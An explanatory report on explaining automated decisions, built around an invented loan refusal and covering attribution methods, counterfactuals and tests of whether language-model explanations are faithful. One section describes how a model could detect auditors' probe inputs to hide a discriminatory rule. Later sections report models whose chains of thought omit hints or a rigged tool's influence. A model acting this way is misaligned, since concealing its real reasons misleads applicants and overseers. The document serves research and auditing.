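For the loan, the smallest changes that work are to cut the debt by €5,000 and either add 4 months in the job or add €600 to the monthly income. Suppose the median absolute deviations are €5,000 for debt, 10 months for tenure and €600 for income. The tenure option then has a distance of 5,000/5,000 + 4/10 = 1.4 and the income option has a distance of 5,000/5,000 + 600/600 = 2, so the program recommends the longer tenure. If another lender applies the same rule to the same applicant, but its customers differ less in tenure and more in income, with deviations of 4 months and €1,500, the distances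 are 2 and 1.4 and the program recommends the higher income.

Wachter and colleagues found a similar effect in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One Black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a predicted result well below average. The program searched for the smallest change to this student's data that would produce an average prediction. With a simple distance measure, it raised the grade average to an unrealistic 5.3 and barely changed the exam score. After the researchers adjusted for the different scales, it left the grade average almost unchanged at 3.4 and raised the exam score to 33.4. Both answers also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race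 was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

### Sufficient reasons

A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts that fixes the decision whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer do so if any fact were removed. The refused applicant has two, {debt} and {tenure, income}, which are the lender's two independent grounds for refusal. Neither tenure nor income is enough alone, since the lender would accept someone with 8 months in the job, €10,000 of debt and an income of €3,500 a month.

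The smallest sets of facts that the applicant could change to reverse the refusal are {debt, tenure} and {debt, income}. Each of them must share a fact with every sufficient reason. If tenure and income both stayed the same, they would still force a refusal, so a change that works must alter at least one of them. Debt alone also forces a refusal, so the change must alter it too. A lender that knows all the sufficient reasons can therefore find the reversing changes by taking the smallest sets that include at least one fact from each reason. The same method recovers the sufficient reasons from the reversing changes, since the smallest sets that include at least one fact from each of {debt, tenure} and {debt, income} are {debt} and {tenure, income}.

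*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) set out this relationship for machine-learning models, using older results from logic. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a fact belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some smallest reversing change. In the invented loan example, each of the three facts appears in both kinds of explanation, and the applicant's postcode appears in neither.

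The relationship also explains why a true reason can be poor advice. In an example from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), a family applying for American public housing has assets above the limit and a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies it. A refusal letter that mentions only the assets is true, but if the family only brings its assets under the limit, it will be refused again. Arunkumar proves that changing the facts in one reason can reverse a decision only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason. In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar examined, at least 95% of the refusals with two or more reasons had no reason that met this condition.

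For short rules, a program can find sufficient reasons exactly. For complex models, people often use an approximation such as Anchors, which looks for a short rule under which the decision nearly always stays the same for similar artificial applicants. Other facts can occasionally change the decision even when the rule applies, so a lender should not describe an Anchors rule as a guarantee.

### From numbers to a sentence

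None of these methods has to produce a letter. The lender usually ranks the results, selects some and fills in a template, or gives them to a language model to write up. For the invented refusal, the sentences might be:

| Method | Result | Sentence to the applicant | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 2, 1 and 1 points, with refusal at 2 | "You had 4 penalty points: 2 for debt, 1 for time in the job and 1 for income. We refuse at 2." | the limits for each fact |
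| Shapley values | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 | "The main factor was your debt, followed equally by your time in the job and your income." | that clearing the debt would not be enough |
| Counterfactual | {debt, tenure} | "We would have approved the loan with a debt of €20,000 and 12 months in your job." | that a higher income could replace the longer tenure |
| Sufficient reasons | {debt} and {tenure, income} | "Your debt was enough for refusal. So were your short time in the job and low income together." | how much each fact would have to change |

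The lender's choices can change the stated reasons even when the model and the applicant stay the same. One such choice is the baseline. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with a different accepted customer, who has €10,000 of debt and 36 months in the job but earns €2,400, the same as the applicant. Replacing one income with the other now has no effect, so income gets zero, while debt and tenure get 1/2 each. A lender that listed only factors above zero would no longer mention income.

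Sudjianto and Burakov produced a similar change in a simulation of credit records. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The delinquency contributed most to the bad score when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average. Regulation B allows the lender to compare an applicant with those who narrowly passed, but the lender still has to decide which of them to use.

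Grouping facts also changes their attributions. If the lender treats tenure and income as a single factor called "employment", either debt or employment is enough to cause the refusal, so each gets 1/2. Debt is no longer the main reason, although tenure and income added up to only 1/3 when they were treated separately. Lenders sometimes have good grounds for grouping. Sudjianto and Burakov group a customer's credit limit, balance and percentage used, because changing one without the others would create a record that nobody could have. But the lender can't tell from a high attribution for the group which of the three to name in the letter.

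Dividing a fact into bands can have a similar effect. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, put age into bands in six different ways without retraining the model. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% had a large change in SHAP values while their class stayed the same. The ranking of the factors hardly changed. The banding would therefore probably have changed a letter that gave percentages, but not one that only listed the factors in order.

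The lender also has to decide how many factors to include. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-risk system in which a language model writes the explanation from the top four factors. Across the dataset, the top *five* accounted for 67.4% of the total attribution, so the explanations would typically omit about a third of it or more.

### Hidden assumptions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four assumptions that make such explanations look more useful than they are. The first is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose the invented lender tells the applicant to reduce the debt and reach 12 months in the job, but doesn't mention income. The applicant might move to a job that pays €2,900 because it looks like an improvement. Changing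 jobs restarts the 12 months, and the income is still below €3,000, so the applicant must wait a year instead of four months.

The second assumption is that dividing each change by the spread of the data is enough to make different facts comparable. The median absolute deviation measures how much a fact varies among the lender's customers, not how hard it would be for this applicant to change it. Earning another €600 a month may be easy for someone who can work more hours and impossible for someone who cares for a relative.

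The third is that the loan can be considered separately from the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who needs a new job's better health insurance would be unwise to stay in their old job just to improve their credit score.

The fourth assumption is that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to yes-or-no decisions. Lenders retrain their models, so a change that would work today may not work in six months. A model is monotonic in a fact if more of it always helps or always hurts the applicant. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours applicants with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. An applicant given "length of employment" as a reason would not know whether more or less time in the job would help. Lenders also set interest rates, so a counterfactual for getting a loan at a high rate may not help someone who can afford only a low one.

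Principal reasons chosen by either of the two comparisons suggested in Regulation B are the factors on which the applicant is furthest below an average, while a counterfactual is the smallest change that would take the applicant past the cut-off. A counterfactual could therefore direct the applicant to an easy change and conceal that their score was low mainly because of something they cannot change. Barocas and colleagues argue that these choices give lenders a new power over the applicant. For instance, without saying anything false in its letter, a lender could choose the counterfactual that leads to the interest rate most profitable for itself.

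### Methods that disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same decision, hoping the results will agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and eight kinds of model, and found that disagreement was common. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

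Later work suggests that many of these conflicts are not real contradictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same output, baseline and way of altering the inputs. In the loan example, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives debt a weight of zero because a small change in debt would not change the result, while the Shapley value of 2/3 comes from a comparison with someone who owes €15,000 less. Both are correct, but a lender that can choose between them can decide whether debt appears in the letter.

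Newer credit models still have this problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important factors across the dataset but ordered them differently, and LIME's top factor ranked eleventh under SHAP. According to the paper, averaging the two rankings would not help because the result would reflect neither method. In a credit example from *XALIGN* (2026), three methods all indicated that being very young had a positive effect on the output. For older ages, two indicated mostly negative effects and the third indicated almost none.

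*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would make the explanations look more reliable, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

The same method can also give different attributions for two models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models 93,510 times across 24 datasets and found that tree-based and linear models had systematically different attributions even when their predictions were identical. One explanation is that SHAP and LIME use artificial applicants, and two models that agree on all the real applicants can still treat artificial ones differently. Each attribution might then be faithful to its own model. Even so, a lender's choice between two equally accurate models would affect which reasons its customers receive.

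### Models built to deceive

A dishonest lender could exploit the artificial applicants. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations to hide what a model does. Suppose the invented lender secretly refused people because of their postcode. It could add a program that recognises artificial applicants by their unrealistic combinations of facts, then apply the ordinary rule on debt, tenure and income to them and the postcode rule to real applicants. An auditor using LIME or SHAP would mostly be testing the ordinary rule, and might report that debt was the main factor.

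Using real people as the baseline doesn't fully solve this, because a Shapley calculation still creates mixtures of two people, and Sudjianto and Burakov do not check whether the mixtures are plausible. An auditor would be safer if they also tested the system on complete records of real applicants, which are harder for the system to distinguish from ordinary applications.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. LIME scored 1 for both resistance to manipulation and stability, while SHAP scored 4 for both. The scores are expert judgements based on the literature, not measurements. ChatGPT drafted them and the researchers revised them. SHAP's 4 for resistance to manipulation seems generous, since the demonstrations of manipulation covered SHAP as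 well as LIME.

### What attributions cannot reveal

A correctly calculated attribution can still mislead an honest lender. Suppose that a model predicts the risk of default from income alone. The predicted risk is 30% at €1,500 a month, falls to a minimum of 10% at €4,000 and rises to 15% at €5,000, perhaps because very high earners in the data have irregular incomes. For an applicant on €5,000, with someone on €1,500 as the baseline, the attribution for income is −15 percentage points. A higher income would increase this applicant's predicted risk, but the lender could take the negative attribution to mean that it would reduce the risk further.

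Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that, like SHAP, is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects, each fact's attribution depends only on that fact's own effect. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, people who use such an attribution to infer how the model responds to small changes in the applicant's facts cannot reliably do better than random guessing.

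Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by constructing a model to match any pattern of behaviour near the applicant and any attribution. They adjust the model's output far from the applicant, which affects the comparison with the baseline but not the model's behaviour nearby. Income can therefore have the same attribution in two models, even though a raise would help the applicant in one and hurt in the other. Even in a very simple family of curves with one input, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

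The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods might work better on real models. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals, and tested the methods on 20 examples per dataset. They used each method to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and a similar method called Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the example sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images. The networks for the tables were small, so the results may not apply exactly to a bank's model, but they show that the problem also occurs outside specially constructed examples.

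Despite these results, Shapley values are still correct under the averaging rule. By that rule, debt accounts for 2/3 of the difference between the two loan applicants. A lender can use that figure to rank its reasons, but should not use it to predict what would happen if the applicant's debt fell. The theorem does not apply to scorecards, which are linear models that attribution methods describe correctly.

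Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: running the model on many altered inputs and seeing how the output changes. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of cases where a small change to ten inputs matters, without false alarms. Checking a single proposed change takes only one run, so the invented lender can enter a debt of €20,000, see that the result is still a refusal, and avoid giving bad advice.

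*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions of correlated inputs. It also finds that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed where attributions to single inputs fail. This is another argument for grouping inputs, although the lender must still decide which input in the group to name.

### Why an explanation rarely proves a decision wrong

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs evidence that it was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations cannot provide this, even when combined with common sense. The researchers judge a decision by the lender's own standard. If the lender refuses people whose chance of repaying is below a certain level, a refusal is a mistake when the applicant's true chance, given the facts in the application, is above that level.

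Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a *larger* loan would have improved the applicant's chances. This seems absurd, and if the applicant's intuition is right, the model must be making an error somewhere. But LIME summarises the model's predictions for many artificial applicants similar to the real one, so the error may concern one of them, and the model could still be right about the real applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for counterfactuals and Anchors. They are even more sceptical of a version of Shapley values based on counterfactuals, which relies on the model's predictions for people very different from the applicant and so cannot reliably show even that there is an error for similar people. Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so an error that may not affect the applicant would give a lender little reason to reverse its decision.

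They propose three kinds of evidence that would be more useful. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender repeats its training process 100 times, varying only arbitrary choices, and 30 of the resulting models would approve the loan. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the 100 models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. This gives the applicant a limited argument, because this minimum is always the smaller of the two shares and so can never exceed 50%.

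Another is a fact the model did not consider but which would change the lender's mind, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The third is an error in the data that would reverse the decision if corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see their data and try out corrected values. If the refused applicant has already repaid half the debt, entering the correct figure of €12,500 removes one sufficient reason for the refusal but leaves the other. The refusal then stands unless the tenure or income figure is also wrong.

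## How language models produce reasons for their answers

Unlike a scoring model, a language model can read the whole loan application as text, including letters and bank statements, and write both a decision and the reasons for it. There are several ways to obtain these reasons. They can produce identical sentences but differ in how those sentences are connected to the decision.

| Route | In the loan case | What connects the reasons to the decision |
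|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | the model refuses, then the lender asks why | possibly traces of the earlier computation, but the model can do without them |
| Chain of thought | the model writes out its reasoning, then decides | the decision can depend on the text, or come straight from the application |
| Selected passages | one network picks sentences and another decides from those alone | the deciding network receives nothing else |
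| Human-defined concepts | the model scores the application on set concepts and adds up the scores | the decision is a sum of the scores |
| Description of internal activity | a second model turns the numbers inside the first into text | training that rewards descriptions from which a program can rebuild the numbers |
| Wording another system's decision | a scorecard refuses and a language model writes the letter | only the information the lender supplies |

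### Explaining after the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through its layers, which compute numbers called activations. The activations from earlier tokens remain available while it writes later ones, so a model explaining why it refused an application could draw on what it computed while deciding. But it can also write a convincing reason from the application, the refusal and the many human explanations in its training data, as could another model that saw only the conversation.

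Researchers were training models to write explanations well before chatbots. In 2018 Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs of sentences in which people had explained why one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. One of their models chose one of these three labels and then wrote an explanation. Another wrote the explanation first, and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone. Both models learned from people's explanations, so they learned to write what a person would write.

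Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare answers and then adjusting the model to produce more of what they prefer. These raters see the text but not the computation that produced it. Suppose an applicant's ethnicity tipped a model's loan decision, and the model produces one explanation that mentions ethnicity and another that cites an unusual income. A rater cannot tell which is true and will probably prefer the one about income because it sounds more respectable. Over many comparisons, training favours explanations that sound right, which are faithful only when the real reason also sounds right.

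### Reasoning before the answer

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a language model writes before its final answer. Writing this text can help the model compute the answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out per token, but once it has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result to compute later tokens. A model might be unable to work out a five-year repayment schedule without writing down intermediate figures, and a wrong figure halfway through would then lead to a wrong answer.

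The hypothetical lender's rule needs only three comparisons, which a model could probably make while reading the application. The model might still write a paragraph of reasoning, but its answer would be the same without it.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a visible step that made little difference to a model's answer. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The researchers traced which internal features contributed to this answer and found that the model had already computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and had relied on that more than on the tool. Someone reading the transcript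 would naturally assume the answer came from the tool.

A chain of thought can be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach its answer. The model still has direct access to the application while it writes, so an applicant's ethnicity can affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

Deployers often cannot read a model's raw reasoning. According to their developer documentation in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered summaries in place of the full text for their main reasoning models, and Anthropic used a separate model to write them. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read everything. Summarizing can also remove reasons. If the raw text mentioned a loan applicant's ethnicity once in several pages, the summary might leave it out, and the lender would have no way of knowing. The applicant may see even less, because the lender decides whether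 to pass the summary on.

### Restricting what the decision can depend on

Other designs build the connection between the reason and the answer into the system. In 2016 Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained one network to select short passages from beer reviews and another to predict the ratings from those passages alone. The training rewarded accurate predictions and penalised long or scattered selections, so nobody had to mark the right passages in advance. If such a system selected "I owe €25,000" from a loan application and refused the loan, the rest of the application could not have directly influenced the network that made the decision.

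But the network that selects the passages sees the full input. It could select the sentence about debt for applicants from one postcode and a sentence about their steady job for applicants from another. The deciding network would then refuse the first group and accept the other, and the postcode would have determined the outcome even though each highlighted sentence is what the deciding network used. An auditor would therefore have to test how the system selects passages as well as what it does with them. Camburu's explanation-first design has the same weakness, since the network that writes the explanation also sees the full input.

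Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, required a model to use concepts that people had defined. Their model reads statements about car accidents and classifies the insured driver as liable, not liable or partly liable. An expert defined eight concepts, such as the insured driver being at fault or the other driver taking no defensive action, and people labelled examples of each in 2,000 statements. The model computes

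$$s_c=\max_i\,\log\frac{\lVert z_i-p_c\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z_i-p_c\rVert^2+\epsilon},\qquad y_k=\sum_c W_{kc}\,s_c$$

Here z_i is the network's numerical representation of sentence i, p_c is the average representation of the labelled examples of concept c, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The score s_c is high if at least one sentence closely resembles the examples. For each outcome k, the model multiplies the eight scores by a separate set of weights W and adds up the results. It then picks the outcome with the highest total. An industry expert initially set each weight to +1 or −1, and training could change its size but not its sign, so evidence that the insured driver was at fault could never count towards "not liable".

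This is close to a scorecard, except that a neural network fills in the entries by reading a text. People can inspect the arithmetic, but the entries can be wrong. In a test on passages that people had labelled, the right concept scored highest only 45.9% of the time. The task was hard for people too, as the two firms that did the labelling agreed on 61.2% of labels, even under a lenient standard. An explanation could correctly identify a sentence that raised the "insured driver at fault" score, even though the sentence was about something else.

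The restrictions also reduced accuracy from 68.7% to 60.8%; guessing would give about 33%. A version that interpreted each sentence in the context of the whole statement reached 66.3%, but in that version the right concept scored highest for only 19.8% of the labelled passages. Its highlighted sentences would also be weaker evidence, because the representation of one sentence could contain information from the others. In a pilot with eight claims adjusters, too few to show much, five worked faster with the restricted model's help and three worked more slowly.

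### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two language models. One receives an activation from the model under study and writes a short description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. For three Claude models, the descriptions preserved enough information to recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

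This reward does not require a description to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept the text readable by first training the model that writes the descriptions on ordinary summaries, then penalising it for drifting too far from that style. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

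Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the descriptions capture more than this. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal link to the output, but argue that they don't establish what the activation represents.

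The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that further training did not make these less frequent. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details, and proposes a different training signal to limit those details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, supplied activations from more layers and earlier words, and rewarded true claims towards the end of training. The descriptions became more accurate but no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is much closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

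Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict which edits will change its ordinary behaviour. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after an AI investigator changed two variable names from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers collected many such experiments and had another AI model predict the effects of the edits. It did no better with natural language autoencoders, or with two other tools that read activations, than with the transcript alone. Where an edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

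A description of the loan model's activations might mention both the applicant's debt and their ethnicity, since the model represents both when it processes the application. It probably wouldn't show which of them led to the refusal. It could still help an auditor find out what the model had inferred about an applicant, such as their gender or occupation. The auditor would need access to the activations, which the deployer of a closed model normally doesn't have.

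### Can a model report its own activity?

A model's explanation of its own answer would deserve more trust if the model could observe what happens inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate. The report must also depend on that state, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The model must not simply infer the state from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must register the state as its own before reporting it, rather than simply producing a word that the state makes more likely. Lindsey had only indirect evidence for this last condition.

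Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented the rest of their answers.

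Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, made the test easier to score. They added a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three small models to name the position. The models were right 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These scores are higher than they would be for a typical concept, because the researchers kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. One of the models also reported a change in 37% of the runs where there was none. The study identified small groups of components that control whether a model reports a change and which position it names, so at least part of the report depends on the internal state.

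In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers added a concept to a model's internal state, then removed it before asking about it. Under some prompts, the model's answers still carried information about which concept had been added. This suggests that a model explaining an earlier answer can sometimes use traces of the earlier computation. But an internal state can also affect behaviour without being reported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an artificially added "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. The model could learn to name the state, but without that training it rarely reported the state more often than in control runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the overall evidence that models have special access to their own states as mixed.

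Success in these experiments is weak evidence that a model can report why it refused someone a loan, because the experiments add one strong, artificial signal, while a loan refusal comes from many ordinary signals acting together.

### Training models to describe themselves

Developers can also reward accurate self-descriptions directly if they have a way to check them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with preferences they had created. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices that 100 imaginary people made between pairs of options, such as two flats or two loans. The researchers assigned each person random weights for five attributes and showed the models only the choices. They then used new choices by the models to estimate the weights the models were using, and compared these estimates with the weights the models reported.

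The correlation was about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. It rose to about 0.75 after the researchers trained the models on correct reports for other imaginary people. Training also improved accuracy for choices where the models used the preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect, since learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them. The reports are global explanations, so a lender would still have to work out which attribute decided a particular case.

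In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict how a hint affects its individual answers. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A" and recorded its answers. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change each answer, and to what. The copy's predictions were completely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, a different model given the same training, and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without the training. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, meaning information that an outside observer lacks.

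Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of many kinds of edits and found no sign that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did, and vice versa. Any privileged access may therefore be limited to simple cases such as hints. Training improved the models' predictions, even on types of prompts not seen in training, but a lender can get the same answers by rerunning the model.

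Free-text explanations would be more useful, since they could include a cause that nobody had thought to test, but Karvonen and colleagues got mixed results with them. The trained explanations helped weaker AI models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Wording another system's decision

A lender can avoid many of these problems by using a scorecard to make the decision and a language model only to write the letter. The model then explains the scorecard's decision instead of its own, and the letter can be no more faithful to that decision than the information the lender supplies.

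The model can still add something false. Suppose the lender gives it the refused applicant's Shapley values, and the value for debt is by far the largest. The model might write that paying off the debt would lead to approval, even though the lender's other ground for refusal would remain. The lender can catch some additions with a program that compares every factor and figure in the letter with the list it gave the model. It can also test any advice by running the scorecard on an application changed to follow that advice. Neither check is possible for a reason the scorecard cannot represent, such as "unstable career", so the lender should remove any such reason.

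## How to test whether stated reasons match the computation

A lender that uses a scorecard can check a refusal letter by adding up the points again. For a neural network, including a language model, there is no list of true reasons to check the letter against. Anyone who has the weights can repeat the computation, but there is no agreed method for translating it into reasons such as "too much debt". Jacovi and Goldberg reject testing an explanation by asking people how good it looks, because that measures only plausibility. For a similar reason, they reject comparing it with the answer a human expert considers right. A faithful explanation of a mistake has to show how the model went wrong, so it may not match the expert's answer.

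Researchers work out something that should be true if an explanation is faithful, then check whether it holds. This approach is better at exposing bad explanations than at certifying good ones, since a single counterexample can refute a claim of complete faithfulness. A determined tester will nearly always find one, so Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. A lender might find, for instance, that its model's reasons are reliable for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed.

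The main tests support different conclusions:

| Test | What the tester does | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added hint | adds a hint that changes the answer and looks for it in the explanation | the model discloses this influence | whether it discloses others |
| Altered reasoning | cuts or rewrites the chain of thought | the answer depends on the text | whether the text names everything that mattered |
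| Mentions and effects | changes one fact at a time and compares its effect with how often explanations cite it | the model mostly cites the facts with the largest separate effects | facts that matter only in combination |
| Prediction | gives an observer the explanation and asks for the model's answers in related cases | the explanation contains information about the model's behaviour | whether the model works in the way described |
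| Stability | makes small edits to the input | similar inputs get similar reasons | whether the reasons are true |
| Internal activity | traces or changes the numbers inside the model | a stated step has a counterpart that affects the answer | other routes to the same answer |

### Adding a hint

Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loans. A tester takes an application that the model approves, adds the sentence "A senior underwriter would refuse this one", and runs it again. If the model now rejects it, the added sentence probably changed the decision, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The tester repeats this with many applications and scores the model by the share of changed decisions whose explanations mention the added sentence.

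In a well-known 2023 test, Turpin and others arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

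In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Training models to reason this way may still help. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chatbot model.

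In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had given it before, and another presented it as taken from the answer key without authorisation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and in 69.7% of those cases the chain of thought openly relied on the hint. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. It was 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and 73.1% for MiniMax-M2.5, two of the newest models. Across all models, it was 79.4% for the answer-key hint but only 35.5% for the claim about the model's earlier answer.

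These figures don't show that models have become more faithful since Anthropic's study. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in that study and 74.8% in Young's, but Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more generous definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

How testers define faithfulness greatly affects the score. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" counted 74.4% of them as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the unclear cases raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, rated 69.7% as faithful. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% with the panel and 53.9% with Sonnet, because the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often argued for the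 answer on other grounds. Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the twelve models by one method and seventh by another. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the tester publishes the scoring method.

The result also depends on which text the tester reads. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. The models were prompted to select an answer, so short replies probably account for some of the gap. Even so, an applicant normally receives only the final text, and a high score for the hidden reasoning would not mean that the letter is faithful.

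The test also covers only the influences that a tester thinks of adding. A model could admit that it followed an underwriter's note and still conceal the effect of an applicant's ethnicity. As models improve, they may also stop following planted hints altogether, which would leave nothing to score. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "vanishing signal problem" and quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness. Open-weight models do not have this problem yet, since Young's hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

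### Cutting or altering the reasoning

If a model really uses its chain of thought, changing that text should sometimes change the answer. Lanham and others tested this on Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with meaningless filler. They measured how much the text mattered by the share of answers that changed, and the results varied substantially from task to task. Barez and colleagues describe a model that explained why the square root of 144 is 12, and still answered 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12".

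An unchanged answer does not prove that the stated reasons are false. A model can often reach the same answer by several internal routes, so blocking one doesn't change the answer. With a rule as simple as the invented lender's, a model could describe its reasons correctly and still give the same answer with the description deleted. This test would wrongly classify the explanation as unfaithful.

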